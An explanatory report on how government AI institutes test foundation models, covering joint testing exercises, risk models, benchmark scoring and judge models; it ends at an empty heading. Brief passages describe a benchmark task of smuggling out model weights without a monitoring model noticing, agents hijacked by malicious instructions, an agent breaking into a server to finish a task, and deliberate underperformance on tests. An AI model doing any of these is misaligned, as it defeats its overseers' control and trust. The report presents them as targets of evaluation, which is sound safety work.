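# How governments test foundation models and assess the risks of advanced AI

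## Who tests AI models for governments, and what they are asked to find out

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on a broad range of data so that people can use it for many purposes. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as Llama 3.1 405B, which the US company Meta released in 2024 for anyone to download. Since late 2023, several governments have set up public bodies to test such models, most of them called "AI safety institutes". Their staff run evaluations, which are sets of tasks for a model with a rule for scoring what it does. The results feed into risk assessments, which are judgements of how likely and how severe the harms from a model are.

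Older kinds of product testing are only a loose guide to testing AI models. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026) contrasts AI testing with the work of the US road safety agency, which runs cars with dummies inside into walls, publishes the data and sets standards from them. A car has one main purpose, and everybody agrees on what a crash is. The same foundation model may summarise a patient's notes, repair a bank's software and write a fraudster's letters in a language that nobody at the developer speaks. No single test covers all of these uses, and a good result in one is weak evidence about the next.

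People also use models under different conditions. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute distinguishes a model's performance in a single attempt from its performance when users rephrase the same question hundreds of times, hoping that one version will work. A model can do well under the first condition and badly under the second. The software around the model also matters, since a model that can search the web or run programs can do things that it cannot do alone. Somebody therefore has to choose which uses, users and set-ups to test, and that choice limits what anyone can conclude from the score.

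### Capability, propensity, safeguards and risk

A model's capability is what it can do when testers set it up to do its best. For example, a model might be able to turn a description of a flaw in a company's mail server into a program that breaks into the server. To measure its capability to write such attack code, testers might give it a hundred known flaws and the tools a human attacker would have, then count the programs that work.

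Propensity is how often a model behaves in a certain way when nothing forces it to. To measure it here, the testers would not mention attack code in the instructions. They might run the model as an agent, meaning it works in a loop with tools and chooses its own next steps, and ask it to recover a lost file from the company's network. Suppose that breaking into the mail server is the quickest way to get the file. The testers count how often the agent does it, which they can't predict from the number of working programs in the capability test.

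Safeguards are the developer's measures to stop users from getting harmful help, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests or filtering its answers. A tester asks for attack code outright, then presents the request as homework or splits it into innocent-looking parts, and records which attempts succeed.

Nobody can judge the size of a risk from a capability score alone, because risk also depends on conditions outside the test. These include how many people would want the attack program, whether a search engine would have served them as well, how fast companies repair their servers and how much damage a break-in does. In an invented example, a model that succeeds on 90 of the hundred flaws may add little risk if companies repaired those flaws years ago and the safeguards hold. A model that succeeds on 40 may add more if its developer has published its weights, the numbers that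 make up the trained model, because anyone who runs a private copy can try to remove the safeguards.

A chemistry test from October 2026 measured both the capability of AI models and their safeguards, though it did not estimate how many people will come to harm. The company Scale AI built the test, DualChem, with the US government's testing centre. It has 600 questions whose answers could serve either good or bad ends, and Scale ran about 30 leading models on it. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the models were generally about 50% accurate, with the best at roughly 67%. The safeguards often failed to stop a response, as models answered most of the questions they themselves classed as potentially dangerous.

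Scores of this kind come from a limited sample of questions, so evaluators usually report a range with them. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if the test were repeated 100 times with new questions of the same kind, about 95 of the resulting ranges would contain the model's true success rate. For a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, ISED gives an interval of 74% to 89%, so another model that gets 87 right may not be better.

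### How testing and risk assessment became shared priorities

In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, governments resolved to support an international network of research on the safety of the most advanced AI. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, some of them issued a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. On 20 and 21 November 2024, the US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Network's *Mission statement* (2024) commits them to research, common practices for testing, shared ways of interpreting test results, and bringing in countries at all levels of development.

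The hosts picked three topics that they thought would benefit from urgent coordination: synthetic content (images, sound and text made by AI), the testing of foundation models, and risk assessment for advanced AI. Most of the money went to synthetic content. The US standards agency NIST (2024) records more than $11 million in research pledges for it in its fact sheet on the launch. The members also brought a trial of foundation model testing and a text on risk assessment.

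The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the trial, a joint test of Llama 3.1 405B. It covered general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and "closed-domain" hallucinations, which are false statements about a text the model has been given. Its main lesson was that small differences in how the testers worked and tuned the model could, according to NIST, affect the results. This complicates the purpose of the track, which the European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024) describes as reaching "complementary testing", because institutes that divide up the work have to be able to rely on each other's results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes therefore presented the trial as a first step towards common practice.

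The joint statement on risk assessment, which the EU AI Office coordinated with the UK, names six aspects of a good assessment, including transparency and reproducibility. It leaves members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes free to conduct and adapt assessments, and to weigh risks against benefits, as international and domestic rules allow. Two governments can therefore accept the same evidence about the mail-server model and still disagree about whether it is cause for concern.

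Two more joint tests followed in 2025. The first, published in February, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). In July, around the time of a meeting in Vancouver, the members tested agents. The AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

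In December 2025 the members met again in San Diego and renamed the Network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) explains the change as a new focus on the science of measurement, and announces the UK as Network Coordinator. The United States, which had been the first chair, remained a member. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American centre wrote that it takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

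On 13 February 2026 the Network published eight points of agreement and five open questions, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out in full. The members agreed that evaluators should:

- fix the purpose of a test beforehand;
- document it so that others can repeat it;
- match the model's set-up to the question;
- check the quality of the results;
- report each evaluation separately;
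- put the main findings in plain language;
- state the uncertainty and make the test realistic;
- take account of different languages and cultures.

They left open whether evaluations need a risk model, which is a step-by-step account of how the property under test could lead to harm. They also did not settle what to prioritize when resources are short, how much to disclose, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test whole AI systems as opposed to the models inside them. All eight points are about how to test well, and none sets a level of capability that would be too dangerous.

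The Network published its first full guidance document in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), which uses the initials of the Network's new name, guides evaluators through automated tests, where a program or another language model does the scoring. It deals mostly with capability and does not cover tests of safeguards, propensity or agents, studies of how much a model helps human users, or the interpretation of results. The common guidance therefore applies to the mail-server model's score on a question set, but not to most of what a government would need to judge risk. Members also published shorter papers on the open questions. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists one from Singapore on testing whole systems, one from Canada on disclosure and one from France on priorities, and names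 agents as the next subject for joint guidance.

### The national bodies and their access to models

An institute that tests a model before release can warn the developer in time to make changes, but it usually needs the developer's consent. After release it can often test without asking anyone, but by then the public can use the model too, and no one can recall the weights if the developer has published them.

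The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026. The latest change accompanies President Trump's campaign to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) discusses that campaign. The new name does not mean that the centre tests a different kind of system. Its earlier evaluations carry the name CAISI, which is still more familiar.

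CAISI gets early access to models through voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026), developers frequently provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. If a model refused every request, testers would learn about its safeguards but not what it could do without them. The agreements also allow work in classified settings, and specialists from other departments can take part. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*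 (2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House added a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities.

CAISI can also test open-weight Chinese models after release without an agreement. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Such evaluations are as much a part of its remit as the search for dangers. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists demonstrable risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but also possible backdoors in adversaries' systems, the spread of foreign AI and the state of international competition. A report that a Chinese model trails the American ones is about that competition and does not show that the model is safe.

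CAISI does all this on $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. ABC News also reported in November 2026 that the centre had no permanent head and that, according to two former officials, its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that findings could be softened to suit the industry, while others think closeness to the president might bring the centre more money. The same report found that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking since August why it no longer published assessments of particular systems. Outsiders seem mainly to have lost access to results, since NIST still publishes guidance on methods. Its draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

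The UK's institute is older and larger. The government launched it in November 2023 with £100 million, according to Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*. In February 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It started without legal power to demand access to models, and developers have given it access voluntarily. In late 2024, for example, it joined the American institute in testing OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. It also tests models already in use.

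The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, works under the EU's AI Act. Since August 2025 the Act has obliged companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models (its term for foundation models) to evaluate the systemic risks they may pose. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) calls the Act the first attempt anywhere to regulate AI risk through a binding framework. Companies can comply by following a code of practice. The code is voluntary, as its drafters explain on artificialintelligenceact.eu, but companies must evaluate the risks whether or not they follow it. Developers therefore test their models first, and the Office judges what they have done. The Act also empowers the Commission to evaluate a model itself and to require access to it, with enforcement to begin in August 2026. CAISI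 and UK AISI, by contrast, have depended on invitations for early access to models.

The remaining institutes are best known for their part in shared work. Singapore's institute helped to lead the first two joint tests, and Japan's helped to lead the second. South Korea has committed $7.2 million over four years to research on synthetic content through its institute. Canada's institute has focused on what evaluators should disclose, and its Network paper argues for openness by default, with exceptions for attack methods and dangerous data. Australia's institute contributed to the July 2026 guidance. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) explains that this guidance is for independent evaluators who assess models on behalf of governments and businesses. The joint tests in which these five institutes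 took part are not based on a published agreement like CAISI's. The Llama trial needed no agreement because Meta had already released the weights, and an institute can test many closed models after release through the same paid interface that any customer uses. The safeguards are switched on in that interface, so if the mail-server model refuses to write attack code, the institute still does not know whether the model is able to.

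## Deciding what to measure

No institute can test a foundation model for everything that might go wrong, so each starts from a short list of harms. All the lists include attacks on computer systems and help with chemical or biological weapons. The British and European lists also include loss of human control over AI and the manipulation of people, which the American centre does not name among its priorities.

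### The harms that come first

The most explicit list is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's code of practice that covers the most advanced models. A company that signs the code must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that the model makes easier or worse;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model;
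- large-scale, sophisticated cyber attacks, for example on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation, meaning persuasion or deception that distorts what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do.

The code treats these as systemic risks, which means they must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, significantly affect the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The code also gives weight to harms that develop faster than countermeasures, can be set off by a few people and are hard to undo. If a small group released a pathogen, the harm would have all of these features. Manipulation fits less well because one conversation does little damage. It seems to be on the list because a single model can hold millions of conversations at once.

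The UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) *Our Research Agenda* sets out a longer list of six areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science (skills that serve medicine and weapons alike), other criminal misuse, autonomous systems, influence on people, and the resilience of society as AI spreads. UK AISI favours risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced models make much worse, and that a government body is well placed to work on, for instance because it can ask the intelligence services what attackers already do. Some of the six areas are not well suited to model testing. To study resilience, which includes over-reliance on AI and markets upset by many interacting agents, UK AISI plans to collect usage data, interviews and field observations.

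The American list is shorter. The U.S. Department of Commerce told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", which favours harms for which a tester can show a specific ability today. Loss of control has been harder to show in that way. CAISI also chairs a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which the government set up in November 2024. TRAINS also covers nuclear and radiological security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. It can cover these subjects because its members include the Department of Defense and ten of the Department of Energy's national laboratories. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

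CAISI also has priorities that have little to do with catastrophe. In March, NIST (2026) listed the centre's focus areas as domestic AI adoption, adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment and protection of American AI from adversaries. These priorities explain what CAISI measured in September 2025, when it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing models). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers cost, security, political censorship and adoption as well as ability. One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones, and downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by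 nearly 1,000% since January.

The Secretary of Commerce presented these results as proof that "American AI dominates". Some of the same figures could also go into a risk assessment, though the price comparison could not. In simulated tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. The download figures are relevant too, because how much that weakness matters depends partly on how many people use the model.

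UK AISI also compares open-weight Chinese models with closed ones, but it does so to track how quickly dangerous capabilities reach the open-weight ones. It reports on its website that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Governments therefore have roughly that long between when an attack skill first appears in a company's safeguarded model and when it appears in one that anyone can download and alter.

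### From a decision to a test

A domain such as "cyber" is still too broad to test. Evaluators can narrow it by starting with the decision that the result should inform. In a paper that UK AISI summarises, France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) advises them to settle what the decision is, who will make it and which results would change the next step. For example, a developer might have to decide whether to release a model with its present safeguards, or a ministry might have to decide whether to tell hospitals to patch their software faster. If neither would act differently after a high score than after a low one, evaluators can postpone the test.

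The next task is to write the risk model, which describes who might cause the harm, what they want, what they already have and each step they must complete. For cyber attacks, UK AISI works out harmful scenarios with the country's National Cyber Security Centre. It then defines the abilities a model would need to help, and considers how much expertise a person would need to get that help from the model. A vague description of the attacker makes the test vague too. The European code has a usefully precise description of outside attackers, though it is meant for protecting model weights from theft. These attackers are comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with their own attack infrastructure but no prior access to the target.

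Loss of control may involve no attacker, so UK AISI borrows methods from the nuclear and aviation industries. Fault tree analysis, for example, starts from an accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it. Staff then split each worrying ability into smaller ones and draw a diagram of which depend on which. Doing this for a model's ability to copy itself across the internet produced a benchmark of 50 tasks. In one, the model must smuggle out a model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without a second language model noticing.

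Once the steps are written down, evaluators look for the one that currently limits attackers most. Suppose an attack takes five steps, and a novice has a 90% chance of completing each of four of them but a 5% chance of completing the other. The whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. A model that made the four easy steps certain would raise this only to 5%, while a model that raised the hard step to 50% would raise it to about 33%. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends comparing each step with and without a language model, partly to find such bottlenecks and to decide where further assessment is worthwhile. The bottleneck varies by attacker. Skilled criminals may already be able to complete every step and lack only time, in which case the model mainly affects how many attacks they can attempt.

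The evaluators can now define the measurement construct, the ability or trait that the test is meant to measure. NAAIMES recommends a precise working definition, a note of what it excludes, and separate measurement of any component skills. "Hacking ability" meets none of these criteria. A better construct would be the model's ability to find unknown flaws in widely used mail software and write programs that exploit them within a day, working as an agent with standard tools and no human help. This excludes tricking employees and hiding from defenders. Finding a flaw and exploiting it need separate scores because a model may be good at only one. Scores from human experts on the same tasks would help readers judge whether a model's score of 10% is poor or alarming.

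Evaluators choose the test last, and convenience can distort their choice. A computer can immediately check whether an attack program works, and UK AISI has built more than 80 automated cyber evaluations. It is harder to check automatically whether a conversation has changed someone's mind. NAAIMES warns that automation pushes evaluators towards measuring whatever a machine can score, and asks them to decide whether to automate as a separate step.

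DualChem, the chemistry benchmark described earlier, shows how a test can measure something other than what its developers wanted to study. The government chose chemistry as the first subject for its partnership with Scale AI, whose research lead told FedScoop that the team wanted to study uplift, meaning how much better a novice does with a language model than without one. But the benchmark scores the models' answers to questions. A correct answer may help a novice greatly or not at all, depending on what the novice could have looked up and can carry out in a laboratory. Accuracy is therefore a stand-in for uplift, and only a trial with people can show how good a stand-in it is. CAISI's draft guidance, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), deals with uplift itself.

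### An intrusion into a company network

Suppose a small criminal group with modest skills wants to break into a medium-sized company, lock its files and demand a ransom. A ministry wants to know whether a new model makes such an attack much more likely. The table gives a simple risk model for this case, with the kind of test that informs each step.

| Step | Test that informs it | What remains unknown |
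|---|---|---|
| Decide to attack and pick a company | None | How many such groups exist and what they want |
| Gather facts about the company and its staff | Automated research tasks | How much this company has made public |
| Get in by deceiving an employee | Experiment with human participants | The company's mail filters and staff training |
| Or get in through a software flaw | Agent tasks on flawed code | How fast the company repairs its systems |
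| Move from the first computer to the important ones | Cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks | How far the real network resembles the simulation |
| Avoid detection | Cyber range with simulated monitoring | How alert the human defenders are |
| Lock the files | Cyber range | Whether the company has working backups |
| Collect the ransom and hide the money | None | Whether banks or police stop the payment |

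Most of the tests in the table measure what a model can do on its own. The ministry also needs to know whether the public version would help this group, which requires testers to attack its safeguards. Finally, it needs to know whether people of modest skill could use the help. UK AISI plans to study this by comparing less skilled people who have an AI model with others who have only the internet.

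Suppose police interviews suggest that groups like this one often get into a network but then fail to reach anything valuable. The ministry should put its money into the cyber range. A cheap question set about computer security would cover none of the steps well, and an excellent experiment on deceptive emails would measure a step the group can already complete. The range also requires the model to connect several steps, which matters because a model that passes each step separately may still fail in a long attack. If the interviews suggested instead that groups struggle to get into the network, the ministry's spending priorities would change.

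For the steps without a test, evaluators need other evidence. The European Commission suggests gathering "model-independent information" from sources such as incident databases, expert interviews and studies of other models on the market.

### Whether every evaluation needs a risk model

The members of the Network have not agreed that evaluators should work in this way. UK AISI's case for risk models is that, at their best, they tie a test to a concrete scenario instead of an abstract ability. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* goes further and argues that a risk evaluation gives meaningful information only if it considers the path from the model to the harm. The European code requires its signatories to write scenarios for every systemic risk they identify and model how each could come about. They must also estimate how likely and how severe the harm is,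 and a later section covers how to quantify it.

However, participants in the Network's discussions pointed out that evaluations do not always measure risk. A public benchmark that compares models' mathematical ability, for example, is not meant to measure harm, and requiring a risk model for it would add paperwork without improving the result. Relying on scenarios is also risky, because they cover only the harms that somebody has thought of. The European code therefore also requires open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour.

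General scores can replace part of a risk assessment. Under the code, a company can treat a new model as "similarly safe" to an older one, and so avoid some duties, if the new model scores no higher on benchmarks of general and risk-specific ability. But the company must also foresee no materially different way the new model could cause harm and know of no other change that would raise the risk, so it still needs a risk model.

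The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because whether testers need a risk model depends on what they claim. To report that one model solves more tasks than another, they need only define clearly what the test measures. If they conclude that a model is dangerous or safe, they should also explain the steps that connect the score to harm, so that readers can check where the conclusion might fail. But other people will quote a capability score as evidence of danger, whatever the testers intended.

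### The harms that official lists leave out

All the choices described so far favour rare and very large harms. On 31 March 2026, 18 American civil rights and civil society groups objected to what this focus leaves out. They were responding to a draft guide to automated tests, which CAISI had opened for comment through NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), which led the response, had used the draft to test whether language models that recommend houses show racial bias or engage in "steering", which means directing buyers towards or away from neighbourhoods because of the buyers' race.

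The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) supports the effort to make testing more rigorous but criticizes the first stage, where evaluators define what to measure. If detecting discrimination isn't an objective at that stage, a test can follow every later instruction and still miss it. The letter asks NIST to require tests for two forms of discrimination wherever civil rights law applies. Disparate treatment occurs when a model gives different answers to people who differ only in a characteristic such as race or religion. Disparate impact occurs when the same treatment leads to worse outcomes for one group. The letter also calls for public benchmarks for housing, lending, employment, criminal justice and other fields where a wrong answer can change someone's life.

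One possible reply is that the draft is a guide to method and leaves the subject to the evaluator. The procedure above also works for discrimination. For a housing authority deciding whether to adopt a model, the construct would be the difference in the neighbourhoods the model recommends to otherwise identical buyers of different races, and testers could measure it by changing only the buyer's race in each request. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that NIST also published a separate draft in August 2026 for organisations that want to build tests around their own objectives. However, the groups asked for more than permission to test for discrimination. They argue that developers tune their models to whatever official frameworks measure, so a harm that the frameworks do not mention may get little attention.

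A better defence of a narrow list is that different bodies should do different work. Few organisations outside government can test whether a model helps with nuclear weapons, whereas a housing regulator or a university can test for discriminatory steering of house buyers and knows housing law better. This justifies a narrow list for CAISI or UK AISI only if some other body has the money and the duty to cover the rest. The EU's code does require companies to consider non-discrimination when they look for further systemic risks. But a systemic risk has to be specific to the most advanced models, and an old, cheap model can steer house buyers as well as a new one can. The groups have therefore found a gap, although a national security institute may not be the right body to fill it.

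### Choosing when staff and money are short

Even a narrow list contains more tests than any institute can run. Mougan and colleagues, several of whom work at the EU AI Office, propose choosing tests based on the legal principle of proportionality, which requires EU measures to be suitable, necessary and balanced. Their paper applies each condition to tests that a regulator might demand from a company.

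A suitable test gives evaluators information about the risk in question. It resembles real conditions, relates to a specific path to harm, follows sound measurement practice and is neither so easy nor so hard that all models get the same score. A test is necessary if no less burdensome test would give as much information. The burden includes the cost of building and running the test and its intrusion on the company, for example by requiring access to sensitive parts of the model. The regulator then judges whether the information justifies the burden, given how risky the model already appears and how large the company is.

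The paper compares three benchmarks for finding and exploiting software flaws. HonestCyberEval shows the model the code that contains the artificial flaws, which makes the task easy and the test cheap to run. BountyBench more closely resembles security experts' work and covers more kinds of task, but evaluators have to set up several connected systems. CyberGym has the largest and most varied collection of flaws and produces the most statistically reliable results, but it also appears to cost the most. Mougan and colleagues consider all three useful. A regulator might start with HonestCyberEval and use the others only if there are signs of higher risk.

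This order works because an easy test is more informative when the model fails. A model that cannot exploit a flaw after testers have pointed to it is unlikely to find one in a real company's software. Success shows much less, because real attackers get no such hint. Failure is good evidence only if the testers set the model up properly and it did not underperform on purpose, which later sections discuss. Once every new model passes the easy test, running it first no longer saves money, and evaluators may as well go straight to the harder one.

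The European code similarly has companies run lighter tests at set points during a model's development, such as after a certain amount of training, and a full assessment before release. The code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for the full assessment for most risks and methods, which suggests how much work a small institute takes on when it promises to cover four domains.

Neither the code nor the paper gives a formula for the trade-off. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that there is no settled way yet to measure how much information a test provides, and that the final choice involves a value judgement. Still, it is fairly clear how the ministry with the ransom case could start. It can interview the police and insurers before testing anything, which costs little and may show which step matters. It can then test the model on an easy version of that step, and pay for a realistic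 cyber range only if the model passes.

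## Question sets scored by machine

The cheapest way to learn something about a model is to ask it a few hundred questions and have a computer mark the answers. Testing software such as Inspect, from UK AISI, and Moonshot, from Singapore, comes with many public question sets, so evaluators can often start without writing their own.

Two official guides cover this kind of test. CAISI released its draft guide to automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff and suggests that such benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money. The Network's July 2026 guidance builds on the draft and still cites the January version.

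### How a computer marks an answer

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to mark. A program compares the model's answers with the answer key, and the score is the percentage that match. WMDP-Chem, the chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, has 408 questions with four options each. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), specialists wrote the questions and at least two experts from different organisations checked them.

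On four-option questions, a model that knows nothing will still score about 25% by guessing. If it knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so a score of 62.5% corresponds to knowing half the answers. In practice this estimate is rough, because a model can often rule out an option or two without knowing which of the others is right. The format also differs from real misuse, since someone trying to make a chemical weapon isn't given four options to choose from. Beam's developers treat the score as a proxy for hazardous knowledge and read it alongside tests of whether the model gives harmful help or refuses.

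Questions with one short answer, such as arithmetic problems, are a little harder to mark because the program first has to find the answer in what the model wrote. If the program looks for a number after the words "the answer is" and the model ends with "so she has 12 apples left", it may mark a correct answer as wrong. Open-ended questions have many good answers, so there is no answer key. Evaluators usually give these answers to a judge model, a language model that scores another model's work.

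A refusal scores zero, just as a wrong answer does, so NAAIMES advises evaluators to record whether the safeguards were on and suggests searching the answers for common refusal phrases.

### Choosing a question set

Before adopting a benchmark, evaluators should write down what it claims to measure and how that relates to what they want to know. The benchmark may measure what they want to know directly, predict it, or have only a conceptual connection with it. WMDP-Chem measures knowledge of hazardous chemistry fairly directly, but its connection with a real attack is much looser. NAAIMES wants evaluators to support such a connection with evidence from risk models and subject experts. Evaluators often skip this step. According to NIST, one of the field's open problems is that claims about an AI system's capabilities, such as mathematical reasoning, often don't match what the benchmark measured.

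The next check is to read some of the questions. An evaluator who reads 50 can see whether the subject and difficulty are as advertised, and may also find a wrong answer in the key or notice that the longest option is usually correct. The questions also need to vary, because four hundred questions about the same kind of reaction share the same quirks, and a model that happens to handle them well will look better than it is. The number of questions determines how small a difference between models the test can detect, as a later section explains.

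A fair human baseline takes work to obtain. ChemBench, another chemistry benchmark, stored molecules as strings of characters that most chemists find hard to read. *Behind the ChemBench Paper* recounts that the team had to build a website that displayed the molecules properly before they could ask colleagues to take the test. Otherwise, the humans would have lost marks for misreading the notation. Many models still outperformed the chemistry PhD students who took part. Few people would conclude that these models could replace the students in a laboratory, so the result probably reflects the questions as much as the models. A baseline from PhD students also doesn't show a government how a novice would do, and risk models for weapons often involve a novice.

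Difficulty matters most for the strongest models. Saturation is the point at which the best models score so high that a test no longer tells them apart. It can set in for most of a benchmark's questions while a few remain informative, and item response theory, a method from educational testing, can identify these. In a common version, a model of ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

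1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *a* describes how sharply the question separates weaker from stronger models. Take two models with abilities of 3 and 4, and set *a* to 2. On a question of difficulty 0, both succeed more than 99% of the time, so asking it is a waste of money. On a question of difficulty 3.5, the weaker model succeeds 27% of the time and the stronger one 73%. If the benchmark has 90 of the easy questions and 10 of the hard ones, the overall scores will be about 93% and 97%. A reader who sees only these averages would probably conclude that little had changed.

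Something similar seems to have happened in biology. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used item response theory to identify what AI has newly become able to do. They found that many benchmark tasks no longer distinguish between models, but a harder group still does. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter for real-world risks. Discarding the old benchmarks entirely would lose those tasks, and reporting only the average would hide the gains. Steunebrink (2026), in *How to Create a Benchmark*, similarly recommends testing agents on tasks near the limit of what current models can do, and reporting where a model fails instead of a single average.

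A benchmark is more useful if others have already run it, because an institute can check its own set-up against their scores. Companies that host models sometimes run compressed copies to save money, or misconfigure them, and either can make a model perform worse. An institute whose score is far below the developer's should look for such a fault before concluding that the developer exaggerated.

### Judge models and rubrics

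To mark open-ended answers consistently, evaluators write a rubric, a grading guide that defines a few levels by exactly what an answer must contain to reach each one. Subject experts should help write it. For long answers, NAAIMES refers evaluators to UK AISI work on rubrics by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrick.

Suppose the ministry wants to test how well a model gathers facts about a target company, an early step in the ransom attack. The testers give it twenty web pages about an invented company and ask who approves payments there. Under their rubric, an answer gets no points if it names the wrong person, one if it names the right person, two if it also cites the page that shows this, and three if it also points out that another page is out of date. The judge model reads the question, the rubric and the answer, and returns a score. Early answers often reveal gaps in the rubric. For instance,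 a model might correctly report that two people must approve each payment, when the rubric allows for only one. The testers can then revise the rubric, but they must mark every model's answers again with the new version so that the scores are comparable.

They also have to check the judge against people. Suppose human experts and a judge model mark the same 200 answers as pass or fail. The humans pass 40 and the judge passes 50, including 30 that the humans also passed. They agree on 170 answers, or 85%. That is only five percentage points better than a judge that failed every answer without reading it, which would agree with the humans on 160 answers, or 80%, because the humans failed most of them.

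Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for agreement expected by chance. It is (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *p* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each marker passes an answer. Here *c* is 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.65, so kappa is about 0.57. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At 0.57, the judge does clearly better than chance but makes enough mistakes to change a close result.

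This judge also passes too many answers, 25% of the sample compared with the humans' 20%. NAAIMES mentions a technique, prediction-powered inference, for using the sample to correct the score for the whole test. In its simplest form, it adjusts the judge's pass rate on all the answers by the average difference between the human and machine marks on the sample, which here is 5 percentage points. If the judge passed 26% of 2,000 answers, the corrected estimate would be 21%. The correction is only reliable for answers like those in the sample. A judge may pass too many of one model's answers because they sound confident and too few of another's because they sound hesitant, so a fair comparison needs human-marked answers from both models.

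Some evaluators use several judges at once. CAISI built a tool in which three models each read transcripts (the full records of what models read, wrote and did during a test) and look for specified behaviour. According to NIST (2025), each reviewer gives its scores, a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. In its published results, CAISI counted a detection only if the average confidence was at least 5. The message numbers let a person check a doubtful case without reading the entire transcript. Three models may still make the same mistake if they learned from similar data, so a panel does not replace the human sample. Steunebrink recommends testing a rubric with human judges first and also running control submissions through the grading process. If an empty answer got two points, for example, that would reveal a fault in the grading.

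Even a judge that agrees perfectly with humans can only apply the rubric it has. The rubric for the invented company rewards a correct name and a citation because these are easy to check. It doesn't measure whether the model's report would help somebody deceive the person named, which is what matters for the ransom attack. Testers may also be tempted to drop the questions on which humans and the judge disagree most. This would make the test look more reliable, but those questions probably need the most expertise. NAAIMES suggests using automated tests mainly as a baseline or for screening, with people reviewing the results from time to time.

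### Leaked questions and secret ones

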